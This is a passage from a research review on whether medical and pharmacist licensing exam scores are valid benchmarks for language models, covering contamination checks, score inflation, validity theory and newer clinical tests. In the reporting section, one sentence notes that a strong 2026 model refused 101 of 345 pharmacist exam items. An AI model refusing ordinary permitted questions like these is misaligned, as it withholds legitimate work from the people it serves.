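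Adjusting for human performance doesn't solve the problem. The ministry set a higher pass mark for the 108th paper, which suggests that candidates found it easier. GPT-4 did slightly worse on it, so adjusting its scores by the pass marks would make the apparent drop larger. With fewer than 300 text-only items in each paper, a difference of up to about seven points could also be due to chance.

A study outside medicine shows that comparing a model's performance before and after its training cutoff can reveal little about contamination. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, GPT-4.1's forecasts were 1.6 points better for periods before its cutoff than for periods after it, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 points worse to 8.5 points better. The two groups also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in the difficulty of their topics, so the effect of contamination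 could fall outside even this wide range.

A model can also score the same on questions from before and after its cutoff even if it has seen the earlier ones. *Test of Time* reports no drop after the cutoff for eight models on mathematics and physics questions covering 26 months. This could mean that the models had not memorised the earlier questions, or that the comparison cannot detect memorisation. Memorisation is even harder to detect in licensing examinations, because a new exam may reuse questions that the model saw in an old one.

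### Rewording questions and writing new ones

Testers can also change a question so that remembering its original wording or answer no longer helps. Shuffling the options is a mild version of this. When Guan and colleagues shuffled the options of MedMCQA questions, GPT-4o and its smaller version lost at most about two points, so neither can have relied much on memorised answer letters.

Rewording is harder to interpret. If a model's score falls, the new version may simply be more difficult or less clear. If the score stays the same, the model may have learned the fact from the original question and applied it to the reworded one. Calculation questions suit this test better, because a tester could change a patient's weight and the listed doses without making the arithmetic harder. A model that was repeating a memorised answer would then get the question wrong.

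A newly written question can't have been in earlier training data, and national examinations provide hundreds of these every year, along with the results of human candidates. Questions written only for testing models lack such results unless the testers also recruit people to answer them. Once a new question is published, it can enter the training data of later models. Its content may also be familiar, because an examiner who needs another question about warfarin will probably ask about the same interactions as before.

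Examiners could also plant marked examples in a test before releasing it, then check later whether models respond to them. This could help with future examinations, but it's too late for the 107th paper.

### Why the Polish study found little contamination

Lasik and colleagues combined several of these methods on the final examinations for Polish doctors and dentists. Besides searching the web, they gave six models a quiz that asked them to pick the original wording of a question from among several altered versions. A model that has seen the question should choose the original more often. They used 200 questions from each of three years, including 2026. The 2026 questions were too recent to have been in the models' training data.

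| Model | 2015 paper | 2020 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 20.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% |
| PLLuM-12B | 16.3% | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8% | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9.0% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 11.1% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Meditron3-70B | 9.5% | 11.5% | 12.0% |

The team published a lowest and a highest estimate of the share of questions each model had seen, and the table gives their midpoint. The estimates for 2015 and 2020 are not clearly higher than those for 2026, although they should be if the models had memorised the older papers.

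The quiz also gave midpoints of up to 19% for the 2026 paper, when the true figure should have been close to zero. Models may sometimes choose the original because it reads more naturally than the altered versions. Some 2026 questions may also have repeated older ones. Either way, the quiz would probably miss contamination affecting only a few percent of the questions.

On the official English versions of the examinations, scores in 2025 were often similar to the 2020–2024 average, and scores in 2026 were not unusual either. Contamination also did not explain how much each model's score fell when the team changed the format of the questions. MedGemma 27B had some of the lowest quiz estimates of contamination, yet its score fell the most of the six models, by about 44 points in Polish and 52 in English.

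The results make it unlikely that these models' scores depended much on memorised Polish answers. The checks are weaker evidence about whether the models had seen the questions, most of which were easy to find online. They also don't apply well to Japan, where the ministry publishes the answers and YakugakuQA provides explanations in a form that is easy to train on.

### Rebuilding a question from its options

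Nananukul and Kejriwal found no sign of word-for-word recall when models completed half-questions. They also took the 2,576 questions that twelve models had answered with and without options, showed the models only the options, and asked them to write the missing question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original.

The two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, each rebuilt the question about a quarter of the time. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did so 9.3% of the time. Models that rebuilt more questions tended to answer more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.87. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would general ability, because a better-informed model is better at guessing what a set of options is about.

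A pharmacist shown only the four drugs in MedMCQA's gout question would easily guess that the question is "Which drug treats acute gout?", because colchicine is the odd one out.

The rebuilt questions look more like guesses than recalled text. On average, the successful ones contained only 18.5% of the original's words, with rarer words weighted more heavily. Two AI raters examined 120 of them and agreed that 107 could have been worked out from the options and textbook knowledge. They found no distinctive details from the originals, but this is fairly weak evidence because the prompt had told the models to write a short question without inventing patient details.

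Judging errors seem unlikely to explain the high success rates, because the judge accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and none of 156 deliberately mismatched pairs.

### How much exposure could add to a score

Models did better on the questions they could rebuild. Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy was 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the rest, a gap of 7.4 points. With the options hidden, the gap was 14.5 points. If the whole gap came from having seen the questions before, the effect on the total score would be:

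> inflation = share of questions rebuilt × (accuracy on rebuilt questions − accuracy on the rest)

For a model that rebuilds 26% of questions, this gives 0.26 × 7.4, or about 1.9 points. The calculation combines the two strongest models' share with the average gap for all twelve, and the strongest models had smaller gaps. Using each model's own figures gives a slightly lower result for all of them:

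| Model | Questions rebuilt | Accuracy on rebuilt questions | Accuracy on the rest | Implied inflation, options shown | Implied inflation, options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20.9% | 89.8% | 83.6% | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
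| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |

Across all twelve models, the implied inflation with the options shown is between about 0.9 and 1.8 points. These figures are estimates based on three assumptions:

- The model had seen every question it could rebuild.
- The rebuilt questions were otherwise no easier than the rest.
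- The model had not seen any question it could not rebuild.

The first two assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Many rebuilt questions look like good guesses, and a question with obvious options may be easy both to rebuild and to answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by comparing different models on the same question. The odds of a correct answer were 1.07 times as high for models that had rebuilt the question as for models that had not, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the 7.4-point gap may come from some questions being easier than others. This comparison would miss contamination that affected all the models equally, though.

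The third assumption could make the estimate far too low, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question from its options. Suppose a model had also seen half of the questions it could not reconstruct, and that seeing them helped it as much as seeing the others. It would have seen 63% of the questions, and the true gap between seen and unseen questions would be 14.8 points, twice the observed gap. The inflation would be 0.63 × 14.8, or about 9.3 points. The experiment found no evidence that this happened but could not rule it out.

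Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity with the questions adds a little to a score but does not account for most of it. On questions that only the larger of a company's two models answered correctly, that model's rebuilding rate was on average 6.5 points lower than usual. If larger models did better mainly by remembering more questions, the rate should have been higher.

### Memorised answers and learned facts

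Learning from past papers isn't always a flaw. Human candidates do it too, which is why sites like Yakugaku Lab exist. For questions about a single fact, remembering the answer is nearly the same as knowing the fact. Someone who learns from an old question that colchicine treats acute gout has learned something useful, and so has a model that can apply the same fact to a new patient.

Whether a model recalls an answer or works it out matters more when the answer applies only to one question. Remembering that the answer to a dosing problem was option 3 does not help with the next patient's dose. In Kunitsu's test, GPT-4 got only 6 of the 14 text-only calculation questions right on the 107th paper, compared with 80% of the other text-only questions. GPT-5.5 missed only three questions on the whole paper, so it must have got at least 13 of its 16 calculation questions right. The improvement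 could be mostly real, since models have become much better at mathematics, but the published score does not show whether GPT-5.5 calculated the answers or recalled them. Changing the numbers in those 16 questions would be an easy way to find out.

Whether contamination matters also depends on what the score is for. Pass marks are set for human candidates who have never seen the paper. If a model has seen it, its result is poor evidence that it would have passed the paper unseen, even if it learned real pharmacology from the questions. That knowledge does count if the aim is to find out what the model knows now.

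Contamination probably did not decide whether GPT-5.5 passed the 107th paper. Removing two points of inflation, or about seven questions, would lower its score from 342 to about 335 out of 345. Removing even the hypothetical 9.3 points would leave it near 90%, far above the pass mark. These figures come from American and Indian questions, and the effect could be larger for a Japanese paper whose answers and explanations have been online for years. The ranking of the best models is much less certain, because GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by only three questions, which a few remembered answers could explain.

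## Whether exam scores predict performance in professional work

Even if memorization and the answer options contributed nothing to GPT-5.5's 99.1% on the 107th pharmacist paper, the score would only show how well the model answers examination questions. A hospital pharmacy needs to know how often it would catch a dangerous dose. Testing specialists have studied how human candidates' scores relate to their later work for decades. They have some evidence that doctors with higher scores give their patients better care, but those doctors had also trained for years before and after the examination. The evidence for models is newer and weaker. A model that scores much higher on exams than another usually does better at other medical tasks too, but its score is a poor predictor of how well it will do them.

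### Four steps from an answer to a licence

Many testing specialists use Kane's account in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), in which validity is a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score, so one test can support some conclusions and not others. Cook and Hatala, in *Validation of educational assessments* (2016), explain this with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is reliable and strongly associated with cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and treatment. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

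Kane breaks the argument from a test to a decision into four inferences, each of which can fail:

| Inference | Assumption | Human pharmacy candidate | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring (answers to score) | The mark reflects what the candidate did | The ministry marks the answers against its own key | A program has to find the answer in the reply, and the tester decides how to count refusals |
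| Generalisation (score to knowledge of the subject) | Other questions from the same field would give a similar score | The 345 questions cover nine subjects, and the candidate has not seen them | The questions may be in the training data, and testers often drop those with images |
| Extrapolation (knowledge to practice) | People who know more in the exam do better at work | Teachers have seen the candidate work, and researchers have followed up doctors with different scores | No teacher has seen it work, and follow-up studies are few |
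| Decision (practice to a licence) | Acting on the score does more good than harm | The law also requires a degree, and colleagues can correct a new pharmacist | No law or custom says which score justifies which use |

Testers can repair the first two steps for a model by correcting the marking program or using a new exam paper. Extrapolation is harder because the evidence has to come from outside the exam. Lasik and colleagues list parts of clinical work that a written exam does not cover, such as taking a patient's history, examining the patient and making decisions with incomplete information. The exam can leave these skills out for human candidates because medical schools and hospitals teach and check them.

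The decision step also changes when the candidate is a model, because the ministry sets its pass mark for individual people. A pharmacist who doesn't know about one drug interaction puts one pharmacy's patients at risk, but a model with the same gap would make the same mistake in every pharmacy that used it. The pass mark is therefore not a suitable safety standard for a widely used program.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine-learning tests in general. They write the argument as:

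> M(F) ∧ A → I

Drawing a conclusion from language models' exam scores requires additional assumptions, and broader conclusions require more of them. To conclude only that a model would do well on similar exam questions, one needs test questions that are independent of the model, representative and numerous enough. To conclude that it would do well in a pharmacy, one also needs evidence that its scores carry over to other tasks.

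Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a test in which models label photographs. When Recht and colleagues collected a new set of photographs in the same way, models did 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much better evidence of how models rank than of how accurate they will be elsewhere.

A model that scores 99% on a licensing exam might not be right 99% of the time in a pharmacy, but the higher-scoring of two models might still be the better choice.

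### Doctors' scores and their patients

Some of the evidence on whether exam scores predict human doctors' performance comes from hospital records in Pennsylvania. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure between 2003 and 2009. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all graduated from medical schools outside the United States and taken Step 2 CK, the USMLE's test of clinical knowledge. After adjusting for the severity of patients' illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, they found that each extra point on the exam was associated with a 0.2% lower risk of death in hospital, or 4% per standard deviation (about 20 points).

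These are relative changes. If 50 of every 1,000 such patients died under an average doctor, about 48 would die under a doctor who scored one standard deviation higher.

A later study, *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2023), covered 196,881 hospital stays for five common conditions and combined doctors' scores from all three Steps. Each standard-deviation increase in score was associated with 5.5% lower odds of death, with a margin of error from about 1% to 10%. Stays were also 1.3% shorter, or less than two hours on a five-day stay, which the researchers thought too small to matter in practice. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presents the results as further support for the exam's role in licensing.

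Neither study could assign exam scores at random, so doctors with high scores may differ from their colleagues in ways that the adjustments missed. Both studies also covered only doctors, not pharmacists.

The true connection could also be stronger than these figures suggest. Boulet (2019), in *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores*, points out that people who fail never practise, so researchers can compare only those who passed. Doctors also work in teams, which makes it hard to attribute a patient's outcome to one doctor. Boulet considers agreement between licensing scores and scores on similar written tests weak evidence, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In one comparison, a set of subject tests explained 68% of the variation in scores on an American licensing exam for osteopathic physicians made by the same organisation.

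The hospital results can't be applied directly to a model. If GPT-5.5 scored three standard deviations above the average doctor, the 2014 figures would imply that about 12% fewer of its patients would die, which isn't credible. The doctors in these studies had all finished medical school and were responsible for patients in hospital. A student who works hard enough to score highly has probably also paid close attention on the wards, so the score is a sign of both knowledge and practical skill.

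A model can learn the same facts from text without having a patient or a supervisor. Some of the benefit to patients must come from the doctors' knowledge, and that part could carry over to a model, but researchers cannot tell from the hospital records how large it is. They have to compare models with each other to find out whether exam scores predict how well a model does professional work.

### Pooling 702 evaluations of 85 models

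Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, did this by collecting 702 published results for 85 models from 168 studies. For each of the clinical tasks, they compared the models' ranking with their ranking on MedQA and other question sets. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

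> ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D on MedQA and B, A, C, D on a diagnosis test. A and B each move one place, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ 60 = 0.8.

The average correlation between MedQA and the clinical tasks was 0.59, the highest of the fifteen question sets they compared. It varied a lot with the kind of task:

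| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients' questions | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management of a patient | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from texts | 13 | 0.28 |

The low figure makes sense because extracting information from clinical notes depends more on careful reading than on medical knowledge. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient records would therefore learn little from MedQA scores.

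Kim and Yoon's description of the tasks as clinical performance in real-world settings is somewhat overstated, since two thirds of the 702 results came from multiple-choice questions. By source, 39% came from quizzes or board examinations and another 39% from written case descriptions. The study therefore partly compares one exam with another, which Boulet calls weak evidence. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with results on tasks from board examinations and 0.54 with results on tasks based on case descriptions. Question format made less difference, with correlations of 0.60 for multiple choice and 0.55 for answers that people rated.

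The individual correlations are also very rough, because the average task had results for only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Averaging many correlations helps, but several rows of the table are averages of fewer than fifteen correlations.

Another weakness is that about 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the scores they had. When they hid some known scores to test the method, the estimates were off by about two points on average. They were probably this accurate because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

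General ability may also explain much of MedQA's 0.59 correlation with the clinical tasks. GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, had a correlation of 0.54 with those tasks, and HumanEval, which tests programming, had 0.52. These figures suggest that larger and newer models do better at almost everything, and that MedQA scores add only a little information about clinical performance beyond that.

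Kim and Yoon also estimated an overall clinical score for each model and concluded that versions of GPT-4 matched or beat doctors. Their ranking puts Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. They warn that Llama's estimate is uncertain because few studies link Llama to other models. The comparisons with doctors come from the same calculation and need similar caution.

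Pooling such varied studies can show that models with higher exam scores have tended to do better on other medical tests, across a range from the first Llama models to GPT-4o. Because every task had its own scale, the pooled results cannot show what score is high enough for safe use. They are also poor evidence for choosing between today's best models, whose exam scores differ by only a few points. Boulet had a similar problem with doctors, because a correlation is hard to detect among candidates who all did well.

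### Pharmacist questions and mismatched documents

Some teams have tested the same models on both knowledge and its use. Ono and colleagues published SogoCheck together with YakugakuQA, their set of past Japanese pharmacist exam questions. SogoCheck tests whether models can find contradictions between two documents, a routine job for staff at pharmaceutical companies. In one pair, the first text says to store a product below 25°C and 60% humidity, and the second says below 26°C and 61%.

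GPT-4o scored 83.6% on the pharmacist questions and 39.1% on SogoCheck. The SogoCheck score surprised Ono and colleagues, who had designed many of the pairs so that simply comparing the two texts would solve them.

The 39.1% is hard to interpret, though. If the set were balanced, a model could get about half right by guessing whether two texts agreed, so the models must have had to describe the difference. Their scores would then depend on how strictly the program compared descriptions. No whole number of right answers out of the set's 200 pairs gives 39.1%, so either the program gave partial credit or the count was different. A language model helped to write the pairs, no people took the test for comparison, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

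The models' order is more stable than their scores. Seven models have scores on both the pharmacist questions and SogoCheck, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.86. But three of the seven are versions of Ono and colleagues' model, JPharmatron, and their order is much less consistent. The version trained only on Japanese text beat the version also trained on English abstracts on the pharmacist questions, but scored 12.5% to the other's 22.0% on SogoCheck. Exam scores seem to separate strong models from weak ones but not similar models from each other.

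### Guidelines and laboratory reports

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, which has three levels. The first uses multiple-choice questions about what a medical guideline recommends. The second presents a short written case that states the clinical question and gives the information needed to answer it. The third gives the model a real patient's laboratory report, with names removed and little background, and the model must identify the problem itself.

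Doctors wrote a checklist for each case, and an automated grader scored a model by the share of points it earned. A response that made an error the doctors had listed as dangerous earned nothing.

| Level | Items | Lowest of ten models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Written cases | 852 | 0.292 | 0.658 |
| Laboratory reports | 365 | 0.182 | 0.447 |

One of the laboratory reports concerns a patient with fatty liver disease. Doctors can estimate the risk of scarring in the liver from the patient's age, platelet count and two liver enzymes, AST and ALT, with an index called FIB-4:

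> FIB-4 = (age × AST) ÷ (platelet count × √ALT)

For an invented 60-year-old with an AST of 60, an ALT of 49 and a platelet count of 150, the FIB-4 index of liver scarring is 3,600 ÷ 1,050, or about 3.4. Doctors commonly treat a value above 2.67 as a sign of probable advanced scarring. An exam question might state the value and ask what to do next. Given only the laboratory report, the model has to connect these numbers and calculate the index without being prompted.

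Zhao and colleagues graded each stage of this work separately. On average, the models scored 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information, but 39% for making the right calculation and 37% for applying the right rule to the patient. They got 16% for recommending what the doctors thought should happen next, and about 17% for stating the relevant medical rule and naming a source for it.

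The last figure is probably too harsh. The prompts asked models to interpret the case and did not ask for sources, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not citing a guideline. Some recommendations may also have been marked too harshly. Most of the guidelines were Chinese, and a model that relied on an equivalent international one might not have received credit. Longer answers scored about 0.06 higher for every extra 1,000 characters.

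Zhao and colleagues caution that the levels differ in format as well as difficulty. The drop from 0.98 to 0.3 or 0.4 combines the effects of harder work and losing the answer options, and the study cannot separate them. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear whether 0.447 is a bad score.

The order of the models is uncertain too. At most seven questions separated them on guideline knowledge, so that level could hardly rank them. The correlation between their rankings on the written cases and on the laboratory reports was 0.19, with a margin of error from −0.51 to 0.73. OpenEvidence, a system made for doctors, came seventh on the written cases and first on the laboratory reports. Ten models are too few to show whether rankings change this much in general, but a hospital that used the written cases to choose a model for laboratory reports would not have chosen the best one.

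### Prescription review by models and pharmacists

A low score on open questions is easier to interpret when human professionals have taken the same test. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, built RxBench to test how well models review prescriptions, a central part of a pharmacist's work. They drew the cases from training textbooks for clinical pharmacists and sorted the errors into fourteen types, such as a wrong dose, a harmful interaction or a drug the patient is allergic to. They gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals, as a two-hour closed-book exam, and to 18 models released by mid-2025.

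| Group | One correct option (51 questions) | Several correct options (10) | Short answer (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in each format | 94.1% | 80.0% | 0.431 |
| Principal pharmacists | 90.2% | 23.3% | 0.322 |
| Senior pharmacists | 85.8% | 20.0% | 0.316 |
| Pharmacists | 83.3% | 22.4% | 0.245 |

The best models were Grok-4, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in that order. On short answers, GPT-4o scored 0.230, below all three groups of pharmacists.

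The pharmacists' scores fell as steeply as the models' when the questions had no answer options. Experienced pharmacists who got 90% of the single-answer questions right earned only about a third of the points for short answers, partly because anyone who names the wrong type of error gets zero for the whole answer, even if the proposed correction is sensible. Scores of 0.3 or 0.4 on an open-ended test may therefore be normal for competent professionals, and Med Evidence Bench's low scores are not evidence that models are worse than doctors.

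The models' lead over pharmacists is less certain than Yang, Bian and colleagues suggest. They report that Grok-4 was significantly better than the principal pharmacists on single-answer questions, but its lead was equivalent to two questions out of 51. A net difference of two questions cannot be significant under McNemar's test if each question is counted once. The researchers may have compared Grok-4's answers with those of each of the three principal pharmacists and added up the results, which would count the model's answers three times.

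The models' wide lead over pharmacists on questions with several correct options comes from only ten questions, scored by exact match. With partial credit, the lead was much smaller. The pharmacists scored between 0.74 and 0.77, and most of the leading models scored above 0.92.

The conditions also favoured the models. The models' prompt for short answers included definitions of all fourteen error types, while Yang, Bian and colleagues describe the pharmacists' exam only as closed-book. At work, pharmacists can look up a dose, and many specialise in one area of medicine. The textbooks may also have been in the models' training data. Yang, Bian and colleagues acknowledge that textbook cases may be tidier than real prescriptions.

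Earlier evidence suggested otherwise. Yang, Bian and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored 8.77 to licensed pharmacists' 9.50 on questions about medicines, but only 5.23 to their 9.90 on prescription review. RxBench suggests that newer models have narrowed or closed the gap in prescription review, at least on textbook cases.

### Who asks the questions

Exams and most of these tests leave out the person who uses the model. In a randomised trial first published in 2025, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios. Participants had to name a likely condition and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

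When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. The conversations showed that this was partly because participants left out important details and did not always take up a model's correct suggestions.

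Bean and colleagues found that neither scores on medical questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. They tested models from 2024, and a newer chatbot might do more to draw out missing details. But more medical knowledge alone would not fix the problem, since the models already had most of the knowledge they needed to name the conditions.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well alone. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

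Microsoft's results look much better for AI. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, describes a test of the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, rather than read a complete description. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

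The MAI-DxO result is much stronger evidence of clinical ability than a licensing exam score, because the system had to decide which facts to look for, whereas an exam question supplies the relevant ones. Its advantage was also large on the ordinary cases, so it does not depend on rare diseases that a generalist would seldom see.

The findings from the Microsoft and Bean trials can both be right because the trials tested different arrangements. MAI-DxO could ask for whatever information it needed, while Bean's participants had to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answers. It is also easier to get facts from a simulated case than from a patient who is frightened or has forgotten the name of a medicine. Microsoft's study is good evidence that AI can be better than generalists at working out a diagnosis from information it can request, but it does not show how well the system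 would do when members of the public type in their own symptoms.

### Whether to retire the exams as benchmarks

In 2025 Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer argued in *NEJM AI* that researchers should stop relying on medical exams as benchmarks. Their case is strongest on how people use the scores. When a company announces that its model has passed a licensing exam, the public takes this to mean that the model is as good as a doctor. That inference is reasonable for a person who has trained for years under supervision, but not for a model. In the Science News interview *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji said that choosing systems based on information that does not reflect how they are actually used "leads to a lot of hubris".

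The exams can also draw attention away from better tests. If developers compete on MedQA, they have little reason to find out whether their model can read a messy patient record.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), who include Raji, do not go quite as far in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They argue that researchers should test benchmarks the way psychologists test questionnaires, by checking whether the scores reflect the ability they are supposed to measure. They compared popular medical benchmarks with real clinical data and found significant gaps.

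The argument for keeping the exams is that a low score is still informative. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski discusses OpenEvidence's announcement that its system had scored 100% on the USMLE, and asks how people would have reacted to a poor score. They might have dismissed the exam as unrealistic, or treated the result as a weakness to fix. The second reaction seems right for a tool that answers doctors' questions. A model that does not know that fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect will miss the interaction in a prescription, however good it is at conversation.

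Exams also come with official answers and human scores, which more realistic tests often lack. Med Evidence Bench has no human comparison, for example, and SogoCheck's scoring is unclear. Realistic tests can mislead too. Kucharski quotes researchers who found that a reported rate of under-triage, in which a chatbot advises less urgent care than a patient needs, depended heavily on the test's format.

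*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes multiple-choice benchmarks as an early signal, but one that researchers increasingly consider insufficient for judging clinical readiness.

The two positions differ less on the evidence than on how people will interpret exam results. Someone who uses an exam only to reject weak models need only assume that the job requires the knowledge tested, not that a high score predicts good work. That assumption is true of checking prescriptions but much less true of extracting information from notes. Raji and colleagues' objection remains strong if readers will treat any published pass as proof of competence, whatever the testers intended.

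A minimum test also has to reject some models to be useful. The 107th pharmacist exam rightly screened out GPT-3.5, but every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested on MedQA in 2026 passed its customary 60% mark. For MedQA to work as a minimum test again, the mark would have to be much higher, and someone would have to show that models below it do worse at the job in question.

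## What studies report, what they omit and how newer tests are designed

Very few people who build medical benchmarks check whether the scores predict clinical performance. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found only one whose builders had compared the two, and that comparison was preliminary. Researchers testing models often leave out simpler details, such as the test date or the prompt wording, which reporting guidelines now call for. The best models score too high on some exams to be told apart, so test designers are replacing those exams with harder, broader or secret ones.

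### An audit of 56 benchmarks

Chen and colleagues selected 56 benchmarks from 482 publications dated 2018 to mid-2025, including MedQA, MedMCQA and tests built from patient records. They scored each benchmark on 46 criteria, with 0 for not met, 1 for partly met and 2 for fully met. GPT-4o produced draft scores, which researchers checked against each benchmark's published paper, code and website. The table shows four of the criteria.

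| Criterion | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builders looked for contamination and dealt with it | 7% | 48% | 45% |
| Evidence links the scores to clinical performance | 2% | 53% | 45% |
| Statistical tests back up differences between models | 13% | 30% | 57% |
| The parts of the benchmark give consistent results | 4% | 23% | 73% |

"Partly met" can require very little. For clinical performance, it means the builders expected a link but did not test it. For statistics, it means they averaged several runs but did not test whether the differences between models could be due to chance. The other 57% published results from a single run.

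The audit's exact percentages are uncertain. According to its main text, 88% of benchmarks fail to address contamination, while according to its appendix, 45% never mention it. The percentages for clinical performance fit a total of 53 benchmarks, not 56. But by any of these counts, at most about one benchmark in eight dealt with contamination properly.

The audit also measures documentation better than quality, because the scorers gave a 0 whenever they found no information. Chen and colleagues tried to show that benchmarks with high audit scores are better guides to clinical ability. They compared three models' results on three benchmarks with the same models' results on 100 published clinical cases. The correlations were 0.995 for the benchmark with the best audit score, 0.946 for MedQA and 0.932 for the one with the worst. With only three models, differences this small are no evidence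 that benchmarks with higher audit scores are better tests.

### What studies of models leave out

*Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies that tested models on Chinese licensing and specialist examinations. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checks the reporting in 246 radiology studies. Few of the radiology studies involved exams, but the full set is large enough to show what medical researchers usually report.

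| Detail | Chinese examinations (14 studies) | Radiology (246 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the test | 8 studies | 36% |
| Exact model version | Not counted | 28% |
| Full prompt | 9 studies | 41% |
| Settings such as temperature | 3 studies | 17% |
| Number of runs | Not counted | 23% |

Zong and colleagues rated ten of the 14 studies as high quality and none as low. A study counts as high quality if it meets ten of the twelve items on their checklist, so it can omit both its prompt and its data and still get the top rating. The checklist has not been validated, and one of the 14 studies is Zong's own.

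Missing test dates cause confusion. Ishida and Hanada's review of 22 Japanese studies gives only a latest possible month of testing for six of them. One is Kunitsu's study of the pharmacist examinations, and Sato and Ogasawara also missed its test date.

The same study shows why a score should be reported with its denominator. Ishida and Hanada list Kunitsu's result as 63.7%, which is GPT-4's average over the 107th and 108th exams when image items count as wrong. On the text-only items of each exam, GPT-4 scored more than eleven points above that average.

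Leaving out the model version can make a result almost meaningless. Two early meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, put ChatGPT's accuracy on medical examinations at 61% and 56% without separating its versions. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (2024) separated them and found 81% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-3.5. These figures are dated, but pooling results for "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" today would mix models that differ even more.

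Suh and colleagues did not count how many studies reported refusals. The omission mattered little when models answered nearly every question, but it matters now that one of the strongest models of 2026 has refused 101 of the 345 items on a pharmacist examination.

### What the guidelines ask for

Three guidelines cover most of this research. One, TRIPOD-LLM, was published in July 2024 and extends an older checklist for studies of medical prediction models. Another, MI-CLEAR-LLM, followed in September 2024 and sets minimum requirements for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. Suh and colleagues drew their list of key details from these two, including the model's name and exact version, the date and method of access, the full prompt, the number of attempts at each question, how the researchers combined repeated answers, and the settings that control randomness.

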